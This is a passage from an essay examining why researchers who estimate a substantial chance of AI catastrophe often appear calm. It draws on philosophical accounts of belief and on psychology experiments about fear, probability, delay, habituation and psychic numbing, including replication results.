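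Schwitzgebel gives the example of Kaipeng, a Stoic who is sincerely convinced that death is not bad and can recite the arguments, but who trembles on the battlefield. The calm researcher is the opposite case, because she is convinced that there is something to fear but does not tremble. It might be accurate to say that she treats the risk as real when she argues or drafts policy, but not when she tries out a new model.

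Schwitzgebel also thinks that Gendler exaggerates the difference in how beliefs and automatic reactions respond to evidence. When he starts parking in a new lot, the direction he automatically walks from the office changes too, sometimes at once. Considered judgments can be very hard to change when they are part of someone's politics or self-image. A p(doom) that a researcher has defended for ten years may be one such judgment.

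Albahari objects that the in-between view gives up a good explanation. A visitor with no fear of heights and a terrified phobic both say that the walkway is safe, draw the same conclusions from this and accept the same bets. If belief explains all this in the fearless visitor, it should explain it in the phobic too. Schwitzgebel's case is partly practical, since he holds that there are only better and worse ways of describing the mind, given our values. In another essay, *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief*, he argues that a demanding notion of belief encourages people to examine how they live. The disagreement is therefore partly about how best to use the word "belief", and two observers could agree on everything the researcher says, does and feels but still disagree about whether she believes in the risk.

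Some philosophers take a stricter view and judge belief by action. David Hunter, whom Schwitzgebel criticizes, holds that people can believe things they themselves judge to be false, so a researcher who lives as though AI were safe believes that it is safe, whatever she argues. Marley-Payne, in *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief*, also rejects the idea that people whose words and conduct conflict believe what they say. Rowbottom's *How Might Degrees of Belief Shift?* recounts that Frank Ramsey described the degree of a belief as roughly "the extent to which we are prepared to act on it". Ramsey added that he could not detect any feeling that varied with how firmly he believed something. On his account, calm is no reason to doubt that a researcher believes in the risk if she works hard on the problem. There would be reason to doubt it if she were also idle, although idleness has other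 causes, such as not knowing what would help.

Rowbottom suggests that degrees of belief may change with the setting. A person's confidence in a claim can shift because her background information changes, as when a knock at the door makes her think someone is outside. It can also shift with her mood while her information stays the same. His example is Antonio, who feels sure at the birth of a child that God exists, but finds the idea foolish when the church gossip group has invaded his house. Similarly, during a seminar on AI takeover a researcher might be 20 percent confident that it will happen, and during her daughter's birthday party only 2 percent. There would then be no gap at the party between her belief and her feelings, because she would feel roughly what she believed at the time. She might still sincerely answer "20 percent" if a guest asked, since people can be wrong about their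 own degrees of belief. Rowbottom claims only that this explains some cases, and it would be hard to confirm, because asking her might put her back in the mood of the seminar.

Some theorists think that the word "belief" covers more than one kind of state. Levy's *Belief and the failure to act or infer* describes Neil Van Leeuwen's version of this view and counts Dan Sperber among the others who hold it. For Van Leeuwen, factual beliefs guide reasoning and conduct wherever they are relevant. A second attitude, which he calls "credence" but which is not a degree of belief, signals loyalty to a group and expresses its values. It resists evidence and has little effect on conduct when getting things right matters. A p(doom) could work partly like this. Someone new to an AI safety group who says "30 percent" shows that she takes the subject seriously, but nobody expects the figure to affect decisions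 such as whether she takes out a mortgage.

Levy is not convinced, and thinks that failures to act have more ordinary causes. People often accept a claim on an expert's word without knowing what follows from it. Even people who have studied some evolution at college tend to reason in ways that contradict it, because it is hard to understand. Other people don't believe what they report. In one survey, 4 percent of Americans reported swallowing bleach against Covid. Researchers repeated the survey and excluded respondents who failed sincerity checks, for instance by reporting that they had died of a heart attack, and those who had clicked the answer or swallowed bleach by accident. After these exclusions, no reports of swallowing bleach remained.

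Surveys of p(doom) rarely include such checks, though AI researchers probably give fewer joke answers than the general public. They seem more likely to include people who give an estimate without understanding the risk well. A communications officer who took "20 percent" from a colleague may have no idea how the catastrophe would happen or what she should do differently. A clearer account of the danger would help her more than a stronger feeling about it. Carlsmith and Hinton already know the arguments well, so a clearer account would not help them.

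### The charge of not quite believing

Yudkowsky and Soares apply this kind of doubt to the labs. In *Making Sense of the Death Race*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they suggest that many engineers and chief executives "don't really quite believe what they're saying". They offer this as one plausible factor among several, alongside money, optimism and habituation to risk. Their reasoning goes roughly as follows:

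1. People who run or work at AI labs say that AI has a substantial chance of killing everyone.
2. Anyone who believed this as firmly as people believe in looking for traffic before crossing a street would show grief, horror and a desperate drive to prevent it.
3. Some of these people show nothing of the kind.
4. So those people probably don't believe it, at least not in a deep way.

Yudkowsky and Soares rely mainly on a remark Sam Altman made in 2015, shortly before he co-founded OpenAI. He said that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, but that "in the meantime, there will be great companies". They doubt that anyone saying this is picturing his friends and their children dead. They think that what people say in public, what they tell themselves and what they actually expect can differ. They also suggest a motive. In 2015, calling AI a world-ending issue could attract attention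 and tens of millions of dollars, and joking about it showed that the speaker was unworried. They acknowledge that they are guessing about other people's minds. Their explanation fits the founders of 2015, for whom superintelligence was hypothetical, better than it fits Coxon, who gave up stock to leave in 2026.

They call what is absent a "missing mood", a phrase from the economist Bryan Caplan. In *The Missing Moods*, on his blog Bet On It, he recommends comparing the mood of a position's actual supporters with the mood reasonable supporters would have. He argues that because war kills innocent people, a reasonable hawk would be sorrowful and would keep looking for a peaceful way out. The hawks he knows are angry and macho, so he gives little weight to what they say. Caplan is questioning how reliable these hawks are, and he doesn't accuse them of not believing in their wars.

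The difference is awkward for Yudkowsky and Soares. By Caplan's reasoning, a flippant tone is a reason to distrust the speaker's 20 percent estimate, and perhaps to take warnings about AI less seriously. Yudkowsky and Soares argue from the same tone that the speaker hasn't absorbed a danger they consider greater than 20 percent. The two arguments are compatible, since a flippant person can be right by accident, but an audience that learns to distrust flippant people may well dismiss the risk too.

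A better model for what they describe may be the "half-belief" of the philosopher H. H. Price, which Gendler discusses. Price's example is a man who steps into a muddy street to avoid walking under a ladder, but walks straight under it without a qualm when he is about to miss a train. A lab executive might treat AI risk in the same way, taking it seriously at conferences and forgetting it when a rival announces a launch. By contrast, Gendler expects that her fear of heights would still make her hesitate on a glass bridge even if her child were in danger on the other side. To tell whether an executive only half-believes in the risk, one would have to see whether the worry disappears when acting on it requires a sacrifice. Even that would not settle the question, because people sometimes abandon things they fully believe in when holding to them would mean giving up too much.

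### Calm about death, calm in surgery

Step 3 of the argument relies on how people behave in public, which, if Coxon is right, can hide private fear. Step 2 has a deeper problem, since people can be certain of something terrible and feel nothing about it. Almost all adults are sure they will die, yet most feel no dread on an ordinary morning, and nobody takes this as evidence that they doubt they will die. Their belief shows in actions such as making a will or naming a guardian for their children. When Rodriguez said that her own death doesn't feel real to her, she was not expressing doubt that it would happen.

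Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that people have had decades to get used to the fact that they will die, and that death usually seems far away. Parents react very differently when a doctor says their child has cancer, and one who shrugged might well not have taken in the diagnosis. This reply is fair, and it suggests looking at how someone reacts when she first raises her estimate or learns that the danger is closer than she thought. Bengio felt dread in the months when his views were changing. A researcher who went from 2 percent to 20 percent in a week and felt nothing would be a better example of someone who doesn't believe in the risk than one who has been at 20 percent since 2015.

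Calm can also be part of doing a job well, as it is for surgeons. A surgeon may tell a patient that an operation carries a 5 percent risk of death and then operate with steady hands. Nobody thinks she made up the 5 percent, because she has also ordered blood, checked for allergies and asked a colleague to stand by. Her precautions are much better evidence of what she believes than her feelings are. A calm evaluator who designs a test she thinks the company's model might fail is in much the same position. The comparison doesn't excuse everyone, since a surgeon usually operates because doing nothing would be worse for the patient, and the patient has agreed to the operation.

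People may also feel no horror because of their values or because they have given up. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves quote Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), who imagined AI killing everyone and asked, "is it so bad?" Someone who thinks it would not be so bad can expect extinction without grief. They also quote Elon Musk, who said in June 2025 that he had dragged his feet on AI for fear of making "Terminator real", and had then somewhat reconciled himself to the possibility of a bad outcome. If his account is accurate, he used to feel the fear and it later faded.

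How much we can infer from a speaker's calm therefore depends on how many believers are calm. Suppose that 90 percent of people who don't believe in the danger seem calm, and that 60 percent of believers do too. If a speaker was equally likely to be either, seeing her calm raises the chance that she doesn't believe from 50 percent to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 60 percent. Nobody knows the real proportions, but if calm is roughly this common among believers, a relaxed interview is only weak evidence of disbelief. It is stronger evidence if the speaker has also taken no precautions and can't name any she would take.

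### "Ten percent" as shorthand

Like some survey respondents, a person who quotes a p(doom) in an interview may have no settled estimate. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, once put the probability of human extinction within a year of something like human-level AI at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%." A former head of OpenAI's team for aligning superintelligence said "more than 10 percent and less than 90 percent". Yudkowsky and Soares, who quote both, note that such figures rest mostly on intuition. A person who gives a single number may be no more certain than these two. By "ten percent" she may mean that she can't rule out catastrophe, finds it too likely to ignore, and has no good way to narrow her estimate. Even Hubinger's "above 10 percent" only sets a lower limit.

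If she is using the number as shorthand, it is a mistake to complain that she doesn't feel "10 percent worth" of fear, since she never meant to be that precise. One way to find out is to check whether she treats the number as a probability. Someone with a settled credence should give a higher figure for catastrophe within fifty years than within five, unless she thinks all the danger comes early. Someone using shorthand may say "10 percent" for both, and may have trouble saying what would move her to 5 percent or to 20.

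Uncertainty about the number is not a reason to relax, however. In a world of about 8 billion people, Legg's range of 5% to 50% implies an expected loss of 400 million to 4 billion lives, and either figure would justify very large precautions. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly say that a number based on hunches can be too low as easily as too high. So the shorthand reading may show that a calm researcher is consistent, but she would still have to explain why she isn't taking precautions.

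### Bets, plans and new evidence

The accounts differ most in what they predict about decisions. Gendler treats a willingness to bet as a mark of belief, but a bet on extinction is unusual because the pessimist has to be paid first. Suppose a skeptic gives the researcher $100 today, and she repays a larger sum in ten years if humanity survives. Ignoring interest, if she puts the risk of extinction in that time at 20 percent, she should agree to repay up to $125, because 0.8 × 125 = 100. If she puts it at 2 percent, the limit is about $102. Her need for cash could easily hide a difference that small, so bets on nearer events, such as whether a lab will report a certain kind of accident by next summer, would be more informative.

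The table gives the most natural predictions for a calm researcher who says "20 percent". Most of the accounts were not written with AI in mind, so these are extrapolations. Albahari's account has no row because, under it, which of the other accounts applies depends on the case.

| Account | Betting | Planning | New evidence of danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alief | Bets at about 20 percent | Deliberate plans fit the estimate, but habits and pace may not | Estimate rises at once; fear lags until she experiences something vivid |
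| Ordinary beliefs and desires | Bets at about 20 percent, unless she dislikes betting | Fits her other beliefs and aims, which she can explain | Plans change if the evidence affects those beliefs |
| In between | Depends on the setting | Fits the estimate in some parts of her life only | Some reactions change and others don't |
| Belief as readiness to act | Bets at the odds her conduct implies | Shows her real estimate, whatever she says | Counts as believed only if her conduct changes |
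| Shifting belief | Odds vary with mood and company | Made in the seminar, dropped at home | Effect may fade when the mood passes |
| Separate group attitude | Avoids bets large enough to hurt | Little change outside the group | Little change unless the group's view moves |
| Not quite believing | Avoids bets large enough to hurt | Plans as if AI will turn out fine | Repeats the warning without alarm |
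| Shorthand for uncertainty | Accepts only very favorable odds, on either side | Keeps her options open | Number may jump or not move at all |

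## Why fear does not follow probability, delay or evidence

A researcher can read a good argument, raise her estimate of catastrophe from 5 to 20 percent, and feel no different. The risk-as-feelings hypothesis, which Loewenstein and colleagues proposed in 2001, offers an explanation. On their account, a danger produces both a judgment and a feeling. The judgment depends mainly on how likely and how bad the outcome is. The feeling depends on these too, though in a different way, and also on how clearly the person can picture the outcome, how soon it might come, her past experience and her mood. Judgment and feeling affect each other, but when they conflict, the feeling often decides what the person does.

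Ned Welch, one of the four authors, showed this by offering students a dollar to tell a joke in front of their class a week later. About half of them watched two minutes of the horror film *The Shining* before deciding. Ten of the 30 students who saw no film agreed to tell a joke (33 percent), compared with two of the 32 who saw it (6 percent). The clip contained no information about the class or the joke, so it presumably made students less willing by frightening them. But the experiment was small, and the students risked only embarrassment.

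The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio and his collaborators studied people who knew about a danger without feeling it. Players won or lost pretend money by turning over cards from four decks. Two decks paid more per card but had occasional losses so large that anyone who kept drawing from them would lose money overall. Patients with damage to the prefrontal cortex understood the game and reportedly wanted to win, yet they went back to the risky decks sooner after a loss than other players did, and often went bankrupt. Other players began to sweat slightly just before drawing from a risky deck, but the patients did not. Loewenstein and colleagues point out that the fearless patients would have come out ahead in a game where the risky decks paid more overall. A calm safety researcher also differs from these patients because she can feel fear about other things.

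Feelings can also change the judgment itself. *Risk Perception and Affect* (2006) uses the term "affect heuristic" for relying on feelings to judge risks. Someone who likes a technology tends to think it both useful and safe, although many useful things are dangerous. In *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (2022), Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues repeated a well-known test of this with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. Participants rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives, read a short text saying that either the risks or the benefits were high or low, and rated both again. Reading that the benefits were high lowered their ratings of the risks, and reading that the risks were high lowered their ratings of the benefits. The text about low risks also changed the benefit ratings, but the text about low benefits did not change the risk ratings.

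The experiment did not show that feelings caused these changes, since participants may have inferred one attribute from the other. If feelings were the cause, a researcher might come to think AI is less dangerous because her AI assistant saves her two hours a day. Her estimate would then have fallen along with her fear, so she would have no gap to notice.

### Shocks at 1 percent and 99 percent

Probability has little effect on fear. In an experiment from *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (2001), Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked some people the most they would pay to avoid a chance of losing $20, and others the most they would pay to avoid a chance of a brief but painful electric shock. At a 1 percent chance, people would pay $1 to avoid losing the money and $7 to avoid the shock. At a 99 percent chance, they would pay $18 to avoid losing the money but only $10 to avoid the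 shock.

Loewenstein and colleagues suggest that fear responds to a mental image, and that the image of an electric shock is much the same whether the shock is likely or not. A worse shock is more frightening because the image depends on the outcome. They expect fear to jump when a danger goes from impossible to barely possible, and to change little as the probability rises further.

FORRT's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one attempt to replicate this paper, by the large Many Labs 2 project, and marks it as failed. The project repeated a different experiment from the paper, in which 40 people chose between $50 and a kiss from their favorite movie star. Seventy percent chose the kiss when they had only a 1 percent chance of getting what they chose, but 35 percent did when they were certain to get it. Among more than 7,000 people in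 the replication, the figures were 47 and 51 percent, a small difference in the opposite direction. The replication did not involve shocks, but its result is a good reason not to rely on the paper alone.

Older experiments that measured fear more directly support the same conclusion. Participants waited through a countdown to a possible shock, knowing how strong it might be and how likely it was. Their heart rate and skin conductance depended on how strong they expected the shock to be, but not on its probability, unless the probability was zero. These participants were volunteers facing a moment of pain, whereas AI researchers are more used to working with probabilities. That experience should improve the researchers' judgments, but nobody seems to have tested whether it makes their fear more sensitive to the odds.

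Relief seems to follow the same pattern. In a study of insect spray, people were willing to pay much more to reduce the risk of poisoning from 5 in 10,000 to zero than from 15 in 10,000 to 5 in 10,000, although the second change removes twice as much risk. A safety measure that cut the chance of AI catastrophe from 30 to 20 percent would be an enormous achievement, but the people who built it might not feel much safer.

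### Ten years without a catastrophe

People who read the odds of a rare event react to it differently from people who learn the odds by experience. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues had 100 students in Haifa choose between gambles. Half the students read the odds. The others had two buttons, one for each gamble. Each press showed a sample outcome, and they could press as often as they liked before choosing which gamble to play for real money.

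In one problem, students chose between losing 3 points for certain and a 10 percent chance of losing 32. The certain loss was slightly better, because the gamble lost 3.2 points on average. Of the students who read the odds, 64 percent took the certain loss, compared with only 28 percent of those who pressed buttons.

The students who pressed buttons typically pressed each one about seven times, which was too few to see rare outcomes reliably. The chance of not seeing a 10 percent event in seven draws is 0.9⁷, or about 48 percent. All 12 students who saw the big loss less often than its odds implied chose the gamble, compared with 6 of the 13 who saw it at least that often. Recent draws also had more influence than earlier ones, so a loss seen early could have little effect on a student's choice.

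*Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* (Barron and Ursino, 2013) summarizes an objection by Fox and Hadar, who attribute the result to sampling error. On this view, many of the students had never encountered the rare loss, so they were not ignoring a risk they knew about. The dispute matters for psychology but less for AI catastrophe, which nobody has experienced. Anyone alive to draw on experience has seen only years in which humanity survived.

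Hertwig and colleagues use the example of a childhood vaccine that causes seizures in about 1 child in 14,000. Parents who look this up may be alarmed. Doctors know the same figure, but they have also vaccinated many children and rarely seen a seizure. An AI safety researcher is in the doctor's position, since she has read the warnings but also uses AI every day without disaster. A newspaper reader seeing a 10 percent estimate for the first time is more like the parent. This may partly explain why, as Axios observed in September 2026, people outside the labs increasingly hear such estimates as "a safety alarm, rather than a probabilistic thought experiment".

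Years without a catastrophe are some evidence of safety, but weaker evidence than they feel like. Suppose a researcher thinks AI is equally likely to carry a 3 percent risk of catastrophe each year or no risk at all. If the risk is real, the chance of ten years without a catastrophe is 0.97¹⁰, or about 74 percent. After ten such years, her credence that AI is dangerous should fall from 50 percent to 0.74 / (0.74 + 1), or about 42 percent. If she expects the danger to come from AI far more capable than today's, her credence should fall less. But she has also lived through more than 3,600 days without a catastrophe, and those days may have affected her feelings more than the calculation did. That suggestion goes beyond the experiment, which measured choices rather than fear, and in which the largest possible loss on a single gamble was worth 64 cents.

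### Waiting for a shock

Fear usually grows as a danger gets closer, even if its probability stays the same. In one study that Loewenstein and colleagues review, people expecting a strong electric shock in 12 minutes had a lower average heart rate than people expecting one in 3 or 6 minutes. In another, people facing a longer wait also reported less anxiety. Similarly, in an earlier version of Welch's joke study, six of the nine students who had agreed to tell a joke the following week backed out when the time came. None of the 49 who had refused changed their minds.

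Being calmer about a distant danger is partly sensible, since there is more time to prepare for it. But the participants in these experiments knew when the shock would come, whereas nobody knows when an AI catastrophe might happen. A researcher who thinks one could happen at any time in the next fifteen years has no countdown to frighten her. If she becomes afraid only when the danger is obviously close, she may have little time left to act.

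The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether people worry more about AI when its effects are forecast to arrive sooner. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug* (2025) describes their survey of 2,440 American adults. Some read a forecast that "transformative AI" would cause job losses by 2026, 2030 or 2060, while a control group read no forecast. Each forecast made people more concerned about unemployment, but earlier dates generally didn't worry them more than later ones. None of the forecasts changed their support for retraining, a universal basic income or limits on automation.

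UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), a press release about the same study, says that the earlier dates did make people slightly more anxious, so any effect was small. The forecasts also did little to change people's views on when the job losses would come. Many participants may not have believed the date they read, which makes the study a weak test of whether fear responds to delay. ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears* dates the survey to March 2024, so even 2026 was two years away, far longer than a 12-minute wait for a shock. The study also concerned job loss, which is very different from dying.

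### Dangers that are hard to picture

People fear what they can picture. One group of researchers found that people would pay more for flight insurance covering death from "terrorist acts" than for a policy covering death from "all possible causes", although the second includes the first. Flood insurance, by contrast, is hard to sell, even when the government subsidizes it. People who have been in a flood or earthquake, or who know someone who has, are much more likely to buy insurance, even after accounting for how likely they think another one is. Their memories therefore seem to influence them separately from their estimates of the risk.

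Global warming may have a similar problem. Loewenstein and colleagues note that policymakers can be convinced that it warrants costly precautions while the public feels too little fear to accept them. They suggest that the reason is evolutionary, since people seem ready to fear snakes, spiders and heights, which threatened their ancestors, but react much less to cars or cigarettes. Fear may lag behind the evidence for new kinds of danger, probably including AI.

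Nuclear war was also a new danger, but people had pictures of it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that the 1983 television film *The Day After* moved its audience because everyone had seen photographs of Hiroshima and millions remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. People have no such images or memories of an AI takeover, which fits Carlsmith's trouble picturing anything better than "nano-bots".

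Trippenbach and colleagues also tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Warnings about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize them, and warnings about existential risk had the least. The researchers are themselves campaigners who argue for everyday messages like those about jobs and children. They also suggest that AI safety staff are unusual in being able to keep working while facing warnings about their own deaths. If so, results from the public may not apply to those staff. A team at the University of Zurich showed more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain AI headlines, some about catastrophe and others about present-day problems such as discrimination. Neuroscience News reports that present harms worried people more. Neither result shows that people expect a catastrophe without fearing it, because they may just think it unlikely.

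Axios asks readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety telling them before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. The warning isn't about the plane they are on, but the scene is still frightening, probably because they are already in their seats.

According to construal level theory, people think more abstractly about events that are far off in time or space, unlikely, or happening to other people. They might think of a wedding next year as a celebration of love, but of a wedding tomorrow in terms of what to wear. If the theory is right, a catastrophe in 2040 might not frighten people much because they think of it only in general terms.

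*Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2025) is a replication, with 11,775 people in 78 laboratories, that tested whether people think more abstractly about things that are distant or unlikely. Participants thought about actions in the near or distant future and described them either by their purpose, which counts as more abstract, or by their concrete steps. Distance in time made their answers more abstract by 0.08 standard deviations, compared with a large effect of 0.92 in the original study. Physical distance and low probability had effects close to zero.

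In *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, the theory's defenders reply that many participants were inattentive or answering in a foreign language, and that some of the materials were confusing. Their reanalysis and a new study both found an effect of time. Even if they are right, these experiments measured abstraction, not fear. The countdown experiments are better evidence that delay reduces fear, and they don't depend on this theory.

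Making a distant risk personal seems to make it feel closer. *The As-If Machine* (2026) reports two experiments, one on science funding and one on satellite security, in which people worked with an AI to write a personalized account of how a long-term risk might affect them. The risks felt closer to these participants than to people who had read an expert's account, by 0.36 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.38 in the other. Their policy views changed clearly on satellites but only slightly on science funding. It is unclear whether the same exercise would make anyone more afraid of AI catastrophe, especially researchers who have been imagining it for years.

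### Hearing the same warning again

A person who moves next to a railway soon stops noticing the trains. This is habituation, the weakening of a response to something that keeps happening without consequences. It could also happen to people who hear every week that AI may kill everyone, or who work in labs where, as Coxon reported, "crunch time" and "endgame" are everyday phrases.

The closest evidence in Loewenstein and colleagues' review comes from conditioning experiments. After a tone has preceded a painful shock a few times, the tone alone causes fear. The fear fades if the tone then sounds many times without a shock, which psychologists call extinction. This is not quite the same as habituation. The fear can return on its own over time, or after another shock. If warnings about AI work in a similar way, a researcher who feels nothing after hearing "10 percent" hundreds of times may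 still have the fear, and one serious accident could bring it back. But a spoken estimate is very different from a tone before a shock, so this is only an analogy.

It makes sense to react less to a repeated warning when the earlier ones proved false, as with a colleague who predicts disaster by Christmas every year. But when someone says every month that there is a 10 percent chance of catastrophe within ten years, none of those predictions has failed yet, so repetition alone is no reason to worry less.

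Surveys don't show clearly whether people have become used to warnings about AI. Trippenbach and colleagues cite polls in which about 60 percent of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI, a share that has held steady through several years of prominent warnings. Habituation alone should have lowered that share, but new people may have started to worry as others stopped. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the audience's median estimate at the Harvard event rose from 50 to 70 percent, and that people who already knew the subject well changed their estimates less. Those people had probably already heard the arguments and taken them into account, so their smaller change isn't clear evidence of habituation. The organizers also didn't ask whether anyone felt afraid.

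Avoidance can look like habituation too. In a study at a state fair, visitors who saw the most frightening films about smoking and lung cancer were less willing to have an X-ray, although they cut down on smoking. A researcher who has stopped reading reports of AI accidents may have lost her fear, or she may be protecting herself from it. Her reaction when a colleague insists on showing her a report could help show which.

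### Two percent and forty percent

Suppose a newcomer to AI safety puts the chance of catastrophe at 2 percent and a veteran puts it at 40 percent. If they have the same catastrophe in mind, the veteran's expected loss is 20 times the newcomer's. Now suppose fear rises with probability like the price of avoiding a shock, in a straight line from 7 units at 1 percent to 10 units at 99 percent. The newcomer's fear is then about 7.0 and the veteran's about 8.2, only 17 percent higher.

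Small differences in their circumstances could easily cancel that out. The newcomer has just read a story in which a family like hers dies, which makes her fear 10 percent stronger, or about 7.7. The veteran has worked on AI for twelve years without seeing a catastrophe and has heard the same warnings hundreds of times. This makes his fear 10 percent weaker, or about 7.4, so he is now slightly less afraid than she is. The straight line and the 10 percent adjustments are invented, but the result doesn't depend much on the exact figures. If fear barely responds to probability, even small influences can outweigh a large difference in estimates.

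Temperament could have the same effect. *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an online study in which people who were less neurotic, less lonely and more familiar with technology tended to view AI's large-scale impact more favorably. The study measured attitudes, not fear, but AI researchers are familiar with technology.

If the newcomer and the veteran compared how worried they feel, they might conclude that they agree about the risk. Their feelings would also be a poor guide to progress. If a breakthrough convinced the veteran that the risk was 20 percent instead of 40, his fear would fall by only about 7 percent on the same straight line, before any adjustments. If the newcomer became convinced that her 2 percent should be zero, she might stop being afraid altogether, although her estimate would have fallen by 2 percentage points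 and his by 20.

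## Why concern does not grow with the number of victims

People do not necessarily fear a disaster more because it would kill more people, or fear human extinction most of all. Their fear of an electric shock, by contrast, grows with the strength of the shock, though hardly with its probability. *If I look at the mass I will never act* (Slovic, 2007) quotes the biochemist Albert Szent-Györgyi, who noticed this insensitivity to numbers in himself. He would risk his life for one suffering man, but he could talk impersonally about a hundred million deaths in a nuclear war: "I am unable to multiply one man's suffering by a hundred million."

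Szent-Györgyi's remark could describe either of two effects. Scope insensitivity, which Yudkowsky and Soares think they see in some lab leaders, means valuing a benefit or harm almost without regard to its size. Psychic numbing means that feeling weakens as the number of victims grows. Either can occur alone. An aid official may feel nothing about two famines and still send ten times as much food to the one with ten times as many victims. A donor may cry harder over the larger famine but give $20 to each. Psychic numbing more directly explains why a researcher might not feel a risk she believes in, but most of the experiments measured what people would pay or choose rather than what they felt.

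### From Hiroshima to newspaper statistics

The term "psychic numbing" first described a loss of feeling under overwhelming horror. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton used it in *Death in Life*, his 1967 book about survivors of the atomic bombing of Hiroshima, who told him in interviews that they very quickly "ceased to feel". This numbness can help survivors and rescue workers cope.

Slovic, a psychologist, applied the idea to people who had seen almost nothing, to explain why well-meaning people ignore genocide. In his account, people help when they feel something for the victims, and they feel something when they attend to the victims and can picture them. Statistics give them nothing to picture, and people attend less closely to groups than to individuals. He writes that the genocide in Darfur was real, "but we do not 'feel' that reality". Some of the public's indifference came simply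 from scant news coverage, since NBC's nightly news spent only five minutes on Darfur in all of 2004. Slovic acknowledges that his account needs further testing, particularly the links between images, feelings and numbers.

AI safety researchers are more like Slovic's newspaper readers than Lifton's survivors, because nobody has lived through an AI catastrophe. Their calm is therefore unlikely to be the protective kind that Lifton described, unless imagining one every day is enough to overwhelm them.

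### Birds, refugees and a seven-year-old girl

In the early 1990s, William Desvousges and his colleagues asked people how much their households would pay for nets to keep migrating waterbirds out of ponds of waste oil. One group read that 2,000 birds died in the ponds each year, another 20,000, and a third 200,000. On average, the groups offered $80, $78 and $88. This is evidence of scope insensitivity but not of numbing, because respondents may have been more upset about 200,000 birds without having more money to spare.

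In *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (1997), Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues kept the number of lives saved the same and varied the number at risk. In one experiment, 162 students considered sending a water-purification plane to camps for Rwandan refugees, where it would keep about 1,500 sick people alive each day. Some camps held 11,000 people and others 250,000. On a scale from 0 to 8, students rated the benefit of sending the plane at 6.5 for the small camps and 4.5 for the large ones. They chose to send it to the small camps 93 percent of the time and to the large ones 59 percent of the time. These figures leave out the 17 percent of students who thought the plane would save more people in a small camp.

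Another 165 students decided how many lives a new treatment must save each year to deserve $10 million. About 65 percent of them required more lives when the disease was more common. They required a median of 9,000 lives for a disease that killed 15,000 people a year, and 100,000 for one that killed 290,000. A further 28 percent gave the same number for every disease, with a median of only 100 lives. When the students later compared three treatments side by side, only about 16 percent ranked them by the share of patients saved. A direct comparison seems to remind people that they care about the number of lives.

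Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues called their effect "psychophysical numbing" and distinguished it from Lifton's "psychic numbing" because their effect concerns how people perceive quantities, not how they feel. Later writers often merge the two, which makes the evidence that people stop feeling look stronger than it is.

In the most often cited experiment about feeling, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007, *Sympathy and callousness*) paid 121 people on a Pennsylvania campus $5 each to complete a survey, then gave them a letter asking for a donation to Save the Children. Some letters gave statistics about hunger in Africa, including that three million Zambians were hungry. Others had a photograph and a short description of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali. On average, people who read the statistics gave $1.17 and people who read about Rokia gave $2.83.

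Half the participants first read a short lesson explaining that people react more strongly to specific victims than to statistics. Among them, those who then read the statistics gave an average of $1.26, and those who read about Rokia gave $1.36. The lesson narrowed the gap only by reducing donations to Rokia. In a later experiment with 159 people, adding the statistics to Rokia's story also reduced the average donation, from $2.38 to $1.43.

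Small and colleagues attributed the larger donations to sympathy, but participants' ratings of how upset, sympathetic and touched they were did not differ significantly between the two letters. The best evidence for sympathy was that feelings and donations were more strongly correlated among people who read about Rokia without the lesson (0.55) than in the other groups (0.33 to 0.39). That suggests people relied more on their feelings when they read about one girl, but not that they felt more.

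### Which effects survive

Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024), in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, repeated this work and found no sign that people favor an identified victim. They estimated that identifying the victim explained none of the variation in people's responses, with a 95 percent confidence interval that reached only 0.3 percent. An earlier meta-analysis of 41 results by Lee and Feeley had found a small effect, a correlation of 0.05. In a signed peer review, Feldman reports that correcting for publication bias (the tendency of journals to print positive results) reduces that correlation to 0.002. He co-authored both the correction and the replication, but he also lists three null results, with 1,508 participants in all, from Moche and Västfjäll, who has often worked with Slovic.

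The evidence for an effect of numbers is somewhat stronger. *Helping one or helping many?* (2019), a meta-analysis of 41 studies with 13,259 participants, found that people helped larger groups of victims less, and expected helping them to feel less good and make less difference. But group size had no significant effect on empathetic concern, or compassion for the victims. People may therefore help large groups less mainly because helping seems futile, rather than because they care less. Publication bias could have inflated these results too.

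Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Numbing or sensitization?*, repeated two of the refugee-camp study's experiments with 4,799 people in the United States and Britain, with mixed results. They replicated the water-purification plane result twice. The other experiment had compared refugee programs indirectly, by pairing each one with a program for roads or jobs. In three attempts to repeat it, participants preferred to save people in the larger camp, the opposite of the original result. Which camp people favor seems to depend on how researchers ask the question.

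Economists who use surveys to value nature object to treating the bird study as typical. Michael Hanemann and Richard Carson, two of the best-known defenders of such surveys, criticized its design. Respondents filled in questionnaires at shopping malls. Two versions put the deaths at less than 1 percent of the bird population and the third at about 2 percent, so all three losses may have looked equally small. Carson's 1997 review found that in most surveys that tested for scope, people were willing to pay more for larger benefits. This is a good defense of the surveys, but the test is fairly easy to pass. A survey may pass it even if people pay only 20 percent more to save ten times as many birds.

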